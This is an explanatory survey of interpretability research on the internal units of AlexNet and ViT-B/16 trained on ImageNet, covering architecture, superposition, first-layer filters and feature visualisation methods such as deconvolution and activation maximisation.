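# What is known about the internal units of AlexNet and Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet

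## The two networks and what counts as a unit

ImageNet classification is the task of assigning a photograph to one of 1,000 categories, such as goldfish or great white shark. The task comes from an annual competition that began in 2010, and it has about 1.2 million labelled training images. A classifier gives every category a score. Its top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose correct category scores highest, and its top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct category is among the five highest.

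Two neural networks that perform this task have become standard subjects for research on what happens inside an image classifier. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented the older one, now known as AlexNet. It is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the image. A variant of it won the 2012 competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, or ViT, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them with the architecture that language models use.

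Both networks are old by the standards of the field, but researchers still study them. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026), for instance, compared human brain scans with AlexNet, a ViT and ResNet-50. AlexNet is useful partly because so many researchers have already measured its units, which is why *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on it. It is also small and takes little compute to run. The ViT is useful because Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept it as close as they could to the original transformer, so methods developed on language models need little change to work on it.

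A unit is one coordinate of a layer's output, which is a list of numbers. Its value for a given image is called its activation. The two networks arrange these numbers so differently that units need a separate explanation for each.

### One image through AlexNet

AlexNet's first five layers, conv1 to conv5, are convolutional. Each has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. The layer slides each filter across the input, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the input values beneath them and adds up the products. The ReLU function, max(0, x), then turns negative results into zero. Each filter therefore produces a map of activations, one for each position, and the filter and its map together form a channel.

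The input image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. The 96 filters of conv1 measure 11 × 11 × 3 and move in steps of four pixels, which gives 96 maps of 55 × 55. Max pooling shrinks each map to 27 × 27 by keeping only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood. Next come conv2 with 256 filters, another pooling step, and conv3, conv4 and conv5 with 384, 384 and 256 filters. A last pooling step leaves 256 maps of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers. The layer fc6 connects each of its 4,096 units to all 9,216 numbers, fc7 has another 4,096 units, and fc8 has 1,000, one per category. A softmax function converts the outputs of fc8 into probabilities.

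| Layer | Units | Map per unit | Activations per image | Pixels that can affect one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 channels | 55 × 55 | 290,400 | 11 × 11 |
| conv2 | 256 channels | 27 × 27 | 186,624 | 51 × 51 |
| conv3 | 384 channels | 13 × 13 | 64,896 | 99 × 99 |
| conv4 | 384 channels | 13 × 13 | 64,896 | 131 × 131 |
| conv5 | 256 channels | 13 × 13 | 43,264 | 163 × 163 |
| fc6 | 4,096 | none | 4,096 | whole image |
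| fc7 | 4,096 | none | 4,096 | whole image |
| fc8 | 1,000 | none | 1,000 | whole image |

The last column gives the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect an activation, calculated from the filter sizes. A pooled conv1 value covers three neighbouring filter positions, 4 pixels apart, so its field is 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels wide. Pooled values lie 8 pixels apart and a conv2 filter spans five of them, so its field is 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels wide. By conv5 the field is 163 pixels wide, large enough to cover most of an object but not the full image.

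Two numbers in the original AlexNet paper are inconsistent with the network's layer sizes. Krizhevsky and colleagues give 253,440 activations for conv1, but its 55 × 55 × 96 output has 290,400. They also give an input width of 224 pixels, but filters of width 11 applied in steps of four need 227 pixels to fit 55 times, unless the image is padded at its edges. The larger conv1 figure brings the network's total to about 659,000, which is closer to the "650,000 neurons" in their abstract than the total with the smaller figure. That total counts every position of every map separately. Studies of single units usually count each filter once, which gives 1,376 convolutional channels and 9,192 fully connected units.

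### The same image through ViT-B/16

The version that researchers probe most often is ViT-B/16. The B stands for "Base", the smallest of the three sizes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built, and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels. The network divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of 768 coordinates, called the patch token. The network puts one extra vector, the class token, in front of the 196 patch tokens. The class token starts out the same for every image, and the network uses its final state to classify the image. The network also adds a learned vector to every token for its position.

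The 197 tokens then pass through 12 identical-looking blocks, each with its own weights. A block does two things to the tokens z:

z′ = attention(LN(z)) + z

z″ = feed-forward(LN(z′)) + z′

LN is layer normalisation, which brings each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. The "+ z" means that each of the two steps adds to the token's vector rather than replacing it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its 768 positions are called residual coordinates.

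Attention moves information between tokens. It has 12 heads, and in each head every token produces a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 64 numbers. For each token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the keys of all 197 tokens, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. A final linear map mixes the outputs of the 12 heads, and the result is added to the stream.

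The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 coordinates to 3,072, applies GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU), and projects the result back to 768. The 3,072 values that GELU outputs are the feed-forward neurons, and there are 36,864 across the 12 blocks. After the last block, a linear layer computes the 1,000 class scores from the class token alone.

### Why the word means different things

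Each channel in AlexNet produces a map of activations, and each position in the map depends on a limited region of the image. For a conv3 channel, this region is 99 × 99 pixels, so a researcher can crop it and look for what activated the channel at that position.

A feed-forward neuron also has a kind of map, because the network applies the same weights to every token. It has 14 × 14 values for the patches and one more for the class token. But in every block, including the first, the feed-forward layer comes after attention, which connects all tokens. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) note in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* that even first-layer neurons therefore have a complete receptive field. Only the patch embedding, before block 1, has a receptive field limited to 16 × 16 pixels. So a high value at the top left patch may depend partly on the bottom right of the image, and one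 cannot tell from the architecture alone whether it does.

Residual coordinate 10 is the same slot in every layer of the Vision Transformer, and 24 successive layers add to it. AlexNet's channels have no such continuity, so channel 10 of conv3 and channel 10 of conv4 share only an index.

### Why one coordinate might mean something

A layer's output is a vector, and one can describe a vector with any set of axes. There is no obvious reason why a single coordinate on the axes the programmers used should respond to anything a person could name.

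The usual answer points to the nonlinearity. Suppose a layer had none. One could then rotate its output by any angle, rotate the next layer's weights to compensate, and have exactly the same network with different coordinates. ReLU blocks this, because it acts on each coordinate separately. Take the vector (1, −1). ReLU turns it into (1, 0). Now rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees first, which gives (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves that unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the axes matter to the computation and training has a reason to put something useful on them. This applies to AlexNet's units from conv1 to fc7 and to the ViT's feed-forward neurons. (Whether AlexNet's axes are in fact easier to read than rotated ones is something that researchers have tested directly, with the method called Network Dissection.)

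No such function acts on the residual stream. *Content based privilege transformer residual streams* explains that the model should therefore compute the same function if the stream and the weights are rotated together. On that argument, residual coordinate 10 should be no more meaningful than a random direction. In trained models, however, individual coordinates do stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, a training algorithm that scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* later supported this explanation with an experiment in which a small language model trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam did not show the effect.

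Both experiments were on language models. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained their ViTs with Adam, so the same thing may well happen in ViTs, but this is an inference. A coordinate that stands out statistically does not necessarily represent anything a person would recognise.

### Three features in two coordinates

A second reason for doubt is that the network may need to represent more things than it has coordinates. This applies even where a nonlinearity singles out the axes. In ViT-B/16, for example, the class token has 768 coordinates and must distinguish 1,000 classes.

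According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have coordinates by giving each feature its own direction, without keeping all the directions at right angles. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents. For example, two coordinates can store three features, "green", "striped" and "dog", as directions 120 degrees apart: (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1). Taking the dot product of the stored vector with a feature's direction and then applying ReLU reads out that feature.

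| In the image | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Read-out for green | Read-out for striped | Read-out for dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| striped | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| green and striped | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the read-out is perfect. When two are present, it identifies them correctly but halves their strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Whether the scheme is worthwhile depends on how often features appear together. If each appears independently in 1% of images, only about 1% of the images that contain any of them contain two or more, but if each appears in half of all images, the read-out is often wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore names rare features as the natural candidates for superposition.

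Now look at coordinate 2 by itself, as someone studying single units would. Its highest values come from green things and striped things, which have nothing to do with each other. Dogs drive it furthest from zero, but downwards, so a search for the most activating images would never turn them up. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts, as this one does, is polysemantic; a unit that responds to a single one is monosemantic. (The example suits residual coordinates, which can be negative. An AlexNet channel after ReLU cannot hold the −1, and would have to pack its features in some other way.)

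Small networks do learn such arrangements. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes networks trained to store five features of unequal importance in two coordinates. When the features were present most of the time, the networks represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, the networks stored more than two, with some interference between them.

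*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns against treating every polysemantic unit as a sign of superposition. In a variation on the example, two features are stored in two coordinates, at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the axes. Both fit without interference, yet each coordinate responds to both features. This account of superposition also assumes that a feature is a single direction, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) departs from that assumption.

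### Which AlexNet, which ViT

Several different networks are called AlexNet. Many unit studies, including Gale and colleagues', used a copy that came with Caffe, an early deep-learning program from Berkeley. The Berkeley group BAIR distributed two versions. One follows the 2012 paper "almost exactly" and reaches 57.1% top-1 accuracy. According to BAIR's notes, it leaves out one form of image alteration during training and starts some weights from a different value. The other, CaffeNet, pools before it normalises instead of after. Some CaffeNets never learned ImageNet's categories, such as the one that MIT CSAIL's *caffe reference places205 nodropout.prototxt* defines for Places205, a collection of scene photographs.

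The version that most people download today, from PyTorch's image library torchvision, differs more. PyTorch's *alexnet* documentation traces it to a later paper on parallel training, not to the 2012 original. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet* specifies 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 channels in the five convolutional layers, for a total of 1,152 instead of 1,376. Its accuracy is nearly the same, at 56.5%. Channel numbers don't carry over between this version and the Caffe copies. Conv4 channel 300, for example, exists only in the Caffe copies, and even when a number exists in both, there is no reason to expect it to refer to the same filter, because the networks were trained separately.

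ViTs differ mostly in their training rather than their architecture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs on three datasets: ImageNet-1k, with 1,000 classes; ImageNet-21k, with 14 million images and 21,000 classes; and JFT, an in-house Google collection of 303 million images. PyTorch's *vit_b_16* documentation lists three sets of Torchvision weights for ViT-B/16. The default set was trained on ImageNet-1k alone and reaches 81.1% accuracy on ImageNet. The other two start from a model called SWAG, which was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, according to a forum answer in *Vision Transformer dataset*. For one of them, the whole network was trained further on ImageNet-1k with larger images of 384 × 384 pixels (576 patches), and it reaches 85.3%. For the other, the SWAG network was frozen and only a final linear layer was trained. It reaches 81.9%, although its internal units were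 never trained on ImageNet's labels.

CLIP and DINOv2 models share the ViT design but are trained on different tasks. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and DINOv2 learns from images without labels. Neither has 1,000 class scores unless someone adds them afterwards. This difference in training also affects the units. Ghiasi and colleagues found neurons in CLIP-trained ViTs that respond to abstract ideas such as morbidity, while ViTs trained on images alone had features for physical objects and shapes.

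## The first filters: edges, colours and positions

The first layer of AlexNet is the only one whose weights make sense as pictures. A conv1 filter is an 11 × 11 × 3 block of weights, the same shape as an 11 × 11 pixel patch of a colour image. One can display the filter as a small colour image after rescaling its weights, some of which are negative, to the range of pixel values.

The picture also shows what the filter responds to, because among all patches of equal overall strength, the one with the same pattern as the filter gives the largest sum of products. For example, a filter with −1 throughout its left half and +1 throughout its right half gives a sum of zero on a uniform patch, because the products cancel. A patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right gives a large positive sum. The reverse pattern gives a negative sum, which ReLU turns into zero.

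Conv2 filters cannot be displayed directly as colour images, because each has 5 × 5 × 48 weights and its 48 slices apply to conv1 maps instead of to red, green and blue. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, noted that researchers had mostly visualised only the first layer for this reason. They built a method, deconvolution, that projects later activations back to pixels.

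Even in conv1 the picture leaves something out. After ReLU, AlexNet divides each activation a by a term that depends on a group of five adjacent channels at the same position, itself included:

b = a / (2 + 0.0001 × sum of the five squared activations)^0.75

Strong activity in neighbouring channels lowers a channel's output, and this effect cannot be seen in the channel's own filter. The order of the channels is arbitrary, so which ones are neighbours is arbitrary too.

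### Edges, gratings and blobs

Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the 96 filters fall into two broad kinds. Many have stripes at a particular angle and spacing, from a single edge to a fine grating. Others are coloured blobs with no clear direction.

Researchers usually describe the striped filters with the Gabor function, a wave that fades out from the centre. *GaborNet* (2019) uses AlexNet's conv1 as its example. For a wave and a fade of equal width in all directions, the real-valued form is:

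g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) × cos(ω(x cos θ + y sin θ) + ψ)

Here θ sets the angle of the stripes, ω their spacing, σ the size of the visible area, and ψ where the stripes fall relative to the centre. Changing ψ by a quarter of a cycle turns a bright bar with dark sides into an edge.

To measure the difference between stripes and blobs, Tamura (2024), in *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, trained 16 modified AlexNets on ImageNet and gave every conv1 filter a colour index and an orientation index. One filter that preferred red scored 0.994 for colour and 0.027 for orientation, while another with slanted stripes scored 0.001 and 0.77. In all 16 networks, filters that were more selective for colour tended to be less selective for orientation and to prefer coarser patterns. The correlation between the two indices was far from perfect (−0.57 in one network), and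 a minority of filters scored high on both, such as one with horizontal yellow and blue stripes. In the same network, 11 of the 128 filters were flat and had no pattern to measure.

Whether an AlexNet learns this mixture from photographs depends on how it is trained. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) describes AlexNets trained without labels. With raw colour images as input, most first-layer filters captured only colour. When the images first went through a Sobel filter, a fixed operation that marks changes in brightness, the learned filters acted as edge detectors. Krizhevsky and colleagues also used raw colour values, apart from subtracting the training average, and got both edge and colour filters.

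*Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) reports oriented structure in learned filters from every layer of AlexNet, not only conv1, with better fits in later layers. Part of that improvement may come from filter size, since a smooth oriented pattern can fit the nine weights in a slice of a conv3 filter more easily than the 121 in a slice of a conv1 filter. Deeper filters also operate on the maps of earlier channels, so a diagonal pattern in their weights does not mean the unit responds to a diagonal edge in the image.

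### Colour on one GPU, edges on the other

The 2012 network was too big for the memory of one graphics processor, or GPU, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split the filters evenly between two. Each conv2 filter receives only the 48 conv1 maps on its own GPU. Conv3 is the first layer whose filters receive maps from both GPUs.

The 48 filters on GPU 1 became largely insensitive to colour and the 48 on GPU 2 largely colour-selective, although nothing in this arrangement specified colour. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that this split occurred in every run, whatever the random starting weights, though which GPU had the colour-selective filters could vary. They did not give the number of runs.

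In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) used feature visualisation to show that the split continues in conv2. It also recurred when they retrained AlexNet, when they divided the early layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained those models on Places photographs instead of ImageNet. In AlexNet's later layers they saw at most dozens of small clusters of units, each on one GPU, and were not confident that these were more than noise.

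The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. If one branch starts with slightly more colour filters in conv1, its conv2 filters receive more colour information and come to depend on it. Training then favours more colour filters in that branch's conv1. This would explain why the branches diverge, but not why they divide by colour every time.

Voss and colleagues looked at InceptionV1, a later ImageNet classifier whose first two convolutional layers are unbranched. They applied singular value decomposition to the absolute strengths of the connections between those layers to find the main patterns in how the filters connect. The strongest pattern separated colour filters from black-and-white ones, and the second appeared to separate coarse filters from fine ones. So colour and black-and-white filters connect to different filters in the next layer even without branches, and branches may only make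 this grouping visible. If so, a first layer with more branches should also separate coarse filters from fine ones. A small model with four branches fitted this prediction, with a fine black-and-white branch, a medium, mostly black-and-white one, a medium colour one and a coarse colour one.

Tamura's results are less uniform. Those 16 networks kept two streams separate through all five convolutional layers. The conv1 filters of the two streams differed significantly in colour selectivity in 12 networks and in orientation selectivity in 10. In 8 networks they differed significantly in both of these and in preferred frequency. In one clear case, the median colour index was 0.46 in one stream and 0.005 in the other. In another network, the medians were 0.007 and 0.019, and none of the three measures differed significantly.

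This weakens the claim that the split occurs in every run but doesn't refute it for the original design. Tamura's networks join their streams later than AlexNet does, and their top-5 accuracy was only 48% to 53%. Smaller training batches tended to give a stronger split, but networks with the same batch size still varied a lot. The correlation between the degree of the split and accuracy was only 0.026, so the split does not seem necessary.

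The two streams can also represent images similarly even when their filters differ sharply. Tamura measured the distances between 1,000 images in each stream's conv1 outputs. The two streams' distances correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 in all 16 networks, including those with a strong colour split.

Torchvision's AlexNet does not divide its layers between GPUs, so its conv1 filters have no colour half and edge half.

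### Repairing the first layer

Zeiler and Fergus used pictures of the filters to look for faults. They found that AlexNet's conv1 had very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. Some filters were "dead", with no useful pattern. They also found artefacts in conv2, which they traced to conv1's four-pixel stride.

The artefacts are a case of aliasing. Suppose the image has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels and the filter moves 4 pixels at a time. Between positions, the stripes advance by four fifths of a cycle, which gives the same values as moving back by one fifth. Before ReLU, the map therefore has a pattern that repeats every 5 positions, or 20 pixels, which is four times the real spacing. With steps of 2 pixels, there are 2.5 positions per cycle, which is enough to keep the true spacing. In general, steps of s pixels preserve only patterns that repeat over more than 2s pixels.

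Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the steps from four pixels to two. The new filters were more distinctive, fewer were dead, and the artefacts in conv2 disappeared. They also noticed that a few conv1 filters came to dominate during training, so they scaled down any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1.

Top-5 error on the ImageNet validation set fell from 18.1% in Zeiler and Fergus's own copy of AlexNet to 16.5% in their new network, and top-1 error fell from 40.5% to 38.4%. The changes to the first layer may not explain all of this improvement, because the new network also moved its conv2 filters two pixels at a time and replaced the restricted connections of the two-GPU design in layers 3 to 5 with full ones. Zeiler and Fergus did not report a network in which only conv1 had changed.

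### The patch embedding of a ViT

One can also display a ViT's first weights as images. In ViT-B/16, the map from patch to token has one block of 16 × 16 × 3 weights for each of the 768 residual coordinates. This map is equivalent to a convolution with filters 16 pixels wide and a stride of 16 pixels.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed the principal components of the filters, which are the patterns that account for most of the variation among them, rather than the individual filters. They judged that these components look like plausible building blocks for the fine structure within a patch. Each component is a mixture of many filters, so the pictures describe the layer as a whole, and an individual filter need not look like any of them.

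The model in their figure is ViT-L/32, a larger network with 32-pixel patches, and they do not state which dataset it was trained on. ViT-L/32 has to compress the 3,072 colour values of a patch into 1,024 coordinates, so it needs a compact set of building blocks. In ViT-B/16, a patch has 768 values and the token has 768 coordinates, so the map could in principle keep everything, and a compact set is less necessary.

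### An edge on a fixed grid

The patches of a ViT do not overlap, so how strongly an edge filter responds depends on where the edge falls within a patch. For example, a filter with eight weights of −1 followed by eight of +1 might be applied to a row of pixels that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right. If the edge falls in the middle of a patch, the output is 8. If it falls four pixels to either side of the middle, the output is 4. If it falls exactly between two patches, each patch is uniform and the output is 0 in both.

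An AlexNet filter 11 pixels wide, with five weights of −1, a zero and five of +1, has a maximum output of 5 on the same row. The filter is applied every four pixels, so its positions overlap. Away from the image border, at least one position gives an output of 4 or 5 wherever the edge falls. Max pooling then keeps that high value.

An AlexNet channel can respond to a vertical edge almost anywhere in the image, while a single ViT coordinate responds to one at a particular place within the patch. The ViT needs more filters to cover other places. When an edge falls between two patches, one token carries a dark patch and the next a bright one, so only a later layer that combines the two tokens can detect the edge.

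Although the first layer slides the same filters across the whole image, its output still depends on where things are. When an edge moves, the high activation moves to another position in the map. Zeiler and Fergus shifted images slightly and found that their network's first-layer activations changed dramatically, while those near the top changed much less.

### Position embeddings

Attention treats the tokens as an unordered set, so a ViT gets information about where each patch came from through learned vectors called position embeddings. At the start of training, these vectors contain nothing about the layout of the image.

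Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared these vectors in the trained ViT-L/32 by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Patches that were close together, or in the same row or column, tended to have similar vectors. With larger grids, wave-like patterns sometimes appeared. The network had learned the two-dimensional layout from a numbered list of patches. The exact pattern varied with the training settings.

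"An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" also tests how much position embeddings matter, this time in ViT-B/16. The test froze each trained network and fitted a linear classifier to its output, using five ImageNet images per class. Accuracy was 61.4% without position embeddings and 64.2% with the usual ones. Embeddings built from separate row and column parts gave 64.0%, as did a scheme based on the distances between patches. Position information therefore improves accuracy, but the network achieves most of that accuracy even when it treats the patches as an unordered set.

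For the study of units, the important detail is that the network adds position to the same 768 coordinates that carry the content of the patch. A residual coordinate can be high at the top left of every image simply because the position vector is high there. To find out what a coordinate says about the picture, one has to compare different images at the same position. (Later layers of some ViTs also have dedicated position detectors, which researchers have found with sparse autoencoders.)

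### The likeness to the visual cortex

Nearly every account of AlexNet's conv1 filters mentions their resemblance to cells in the brain. Gabor functions are a standard model of simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals, as *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) notes. The split between the GPUs also has a counterpart in the primary visual cortex (V1). Cells inside regions called blobs respond to colour but not to orientation, while cells between the blobs respond to orientation and brightness, according to the summary in *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis* (2019). Voss and colleagues point to a similar division in the next area, V2, but say they are unsure how useful the comparison is.

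The likeness extends to AlexNet's activations. *Analysis based on neural representation of natural object surfaces* compared them with recorded neural responses and found that the lower layers were more similar to V1 than to the later visual areas V4 and IT. Krizhevsky and colleagues did not design the filters but started from random weights, so it is fair to conclude that training on object recognition is enough to produce oriented filters and colour filters of this general kind.

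However, some of the resemblance was built in. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* points out that the primate visual system inspired the convolutional design. That design includes small receptive fields that grow from layer to layer, so finding them in AlexNet is not evidence that training produced them. The filters' orientations and colours are better evidence of the effect of training, because the design does not specify them.

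AlexNet's layers also do not correspond neatly to the stages of the visual system. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* found that AlexNet's first-layer colour units respond broadly to two directions in colour space, much like cells in the thalamus, which passes signals from the eye to the cortex. The same layer contains edge filters, which resemble cells one stage later, in the cortex. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) describes a different network with an extra filtering stage in front. The next layer contained only sharply oriented filters when that stage was present, but a mix of oriented and blob-like filters, as in AlexNet, without it.

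A match with human vision in the first layer is weak evidence about the rest of the network. *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (Flachot, 2022) found many parallels with human colour vision in networks trained to recognise objects, but the networks were far more sensitive than people to the loss of colour. Flachot also cites earlier work in which noise too faint for people to see made such networks misclassify images.

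## Images that excite AlexNet's units

From conv2 onwards, a filter's weights can't be viewed as a picture of what it responds to. Researchers therefore look for images that strongly activate a unit and ask what those images have in common. They can take the images from a collection of photographs or construct them with an algorithm. Either way, they assume that the images with the highest activations also explain how the unit behaves on ordinary images.

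### Sorting photographs by activation

The simplest method treats a unit as if it were an object detector. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) computed a unit's activation on about 10 million regions from photographs not used in training. They ranked the regions by activation, removed those that overlapped a higher-ranked one, and displayed the top 16. They showed the regions separately instead of averaging them, so that they could see the different kinds of image that excite the same unit.

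Units in pool5, the pooled output of AlexNet's conv5, have receptive fields 195 pixels wide in an input 227 pixels wide. One unit responded to people, one to text, one to red blobs and one to shiny reflections. Another responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. A single visual pattern might explain both responses, since a dog's eyes and nose are three dark dots on a lighter background, so this unit may not be polysemantic even though it looks it.

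Girshick and colleagues concluded that a small number of the layer's units are tuned to object classes, and that the layer represents shape, texture, colour and material across many units together. After training the network on ImageNet, they had trained it further on PASCAL VOC, whose 20 classes include people and dogs, and this may have affected the units.

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou et al., 2014) counted 15 dog detectors among the 256 pool5 units of a network trained only on ImageNet, and several more units for parts of dogs, such as the legs. ImageNet has many animal categories, so the units roughly follow what the network has to classify. In a matching network trained on scenes, 115 pool5 units did not detect objects.

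A weakness of sorting is that photographs contain many things at once. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. The photograph alone does not show whether the grass contributes to the response.

### Projecting an activation back to pixels

Deconvolution, the method of Zeiler and Fergus, narrows this down by finding the parts of a photograph that produced a particular activation. They first pass the photograph through the network. In the layer of interest, they keep one activation and set all the others to zero. Then they work back towards the pixels with three operations:

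1. **Unpooling.** The method records where in each neighbourhood max pooling found the largest value. If a neighbourhood contained 2, 7 and 3, pooling passed on the 7, and the record points to the second place. On the way back, the value goes to the second place and the others get zero.
2. **Rectification.** ReLU removes negative values, since the activations in the layer below cannot be negative either.
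3. **Filtering.** The layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, turn its maps into maps for the layer below.

The result looks like a small piece of the original photograph in which the parts that contributed most to the activation stand out. Zeiler and Fergus made such projections for the nine strongest activations of each channel they displayed. For one channel in layer 5, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections all showed the grass in the background.

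"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" checked its projections by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording a channel's total activation. The activation fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection. The same experiment showed that a channel can respond strongly without mattering much for the classification. In a photograph of a car, the strongest layer-5 channel responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

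A projection explains one activation in one photograph. It must resemble that photograph to some extent, because the recorded positions come from the photograph. Projections also cannot reveal that a unit responds to something if no photograph in the collection contains it.

### Constructing an image by optimisation

Activation maximisation needs no photographs. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, describe it as a search for the image

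x* = argmax over x of (aᵢ(x) − R(x))

where aᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i on image x, and R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural. The search usually starts from random pixels. At each step, the algorithm calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation and moves all the pixels in the direction that increases it. In practice, Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with an operation r, called a regulariser, that makes the image slightly more natural after each step:

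x ← r(x + η ∂aᵢ/∂x)

Here η is the step size and ∂aᵢ/∂x is the gradient, the effect of each pixel on the activation.

A conv1 filter w shows why the regulariser is necessary. Before normalisation, its activation on a patch x is the sum of products w · x, so the gradient is w. Without a regulariser, every step adds ηw and the patch grows stronger without limit. If r shrinks every pixel value by 1% after each step, the patch stops changing when x = 0.99(x + ηw), which gives x = 99ηw. This is the filter at higher contrast, so in conv1 the method gives the same picture as displaying the weights. In later layers the gradient depends on the current image, and different starting points can lead to different results.

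Without regularisation, the images for deeper units have extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns and copies of a motif with no overall structure. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively attribute the fine patterns to large weights between conv1 and conv2. The five coarsest edge filters in conv1 had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest, so a conv2 unit may need larger weights on the fine filters for them to have a comparable influence. The gradient passes back through the same weights, which would make fine patterns grow fastest in the image.

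Yosinski and colleagues combined four regularisers to counteract these problems. Decay shrinks all pixel values, which prevents a few extreme ones from dominating. Blurring removes fine patterns. Norm clipping sets the weakest pixels to zero. Contribution clipping does the same to the pixels that contribute least to the activation. The algorithm estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying its values by their gradients. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and selected four complementary ones.

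| Decay per step | Blur | Pixels clipped by norm | Pixels clipped by contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | width 0.5, every 4 steps | lowest 50% | none | a few important regions |
| 30% | none | lowest 20% | none | fine patterns |
| 0.01% | width 1.0, every 4 steps | none | none | coarse, smooth patterns |
| none | width 0.5, every 4 steps | none | lowest 90% | only the most influential tenth of the pixels |

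The four combinations gave visibly different pictures of the output unit for gorillas, so the style of an optimised image is partly the researcher's choice. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015), for example, used a different regulariser, total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels but blurs sharp edges less.

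### From textures to faces

These methods show similar changes in the units with depth. In Zeiler and Fergus's modified version of AlexNet, which had smaller conv1 filters, layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to text and to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had channels for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had channels for whole objects in various poses, such as keyboards and dogs. During training, the lower layers settled within a few passes through the images, while the upper ones took 40 to 50. Zeiler and Fergus showed only the first two layers of the original AlexNet.

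Yosinski and colleagues studied a network much closer to AlexNet, which they trained on ImageNet with Caffe. They used optimised images and a program that displays every activation live while someone moves objects in front of a webcam. They found channels in conv4 and conv5 that respond to text, flowers, fruit and faces.

The best known is conv5 channel 151, which responds to faces at different sizes, in different poses and under different lighting. ImageNet has no face category, although many of its photographs contain faces. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the network learned to detect them because they are useful for recognising other categories. The nine training images that excited channel 151 most all showed human faces, but the channel also responded to a cat and to lions, so "human face" would have been too narrow a label. (The number 151 applies only to this copy of the network.)

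A more serious problem with looking only at the top images is that a few extreme examples can make a unit look more specialised than it is. The top nine photographs for conv5 channel 2 all showed dog faces, yet the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of the webcam. The optimised images partly showed the response to flowers.

Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the later convolutional layers are "somewhat local", meaning that single channels often, but not always, correspond to natural parts such as wheels or faces. They selected the clearest images for the main part of their paper, but also published an image for every convolutional channel.

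### Several kinds of image for one unit

Optimisation normally aims for a single best image, but if a unit responds to things that look very different, that image can be a mixture of them. For example, the output unit for grocery stores has to respond to both rows of fruit and shopfronts. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) therefore used a variant of AlexNet to produce a separate image for each type of thing, or facet, that a unit responds to.

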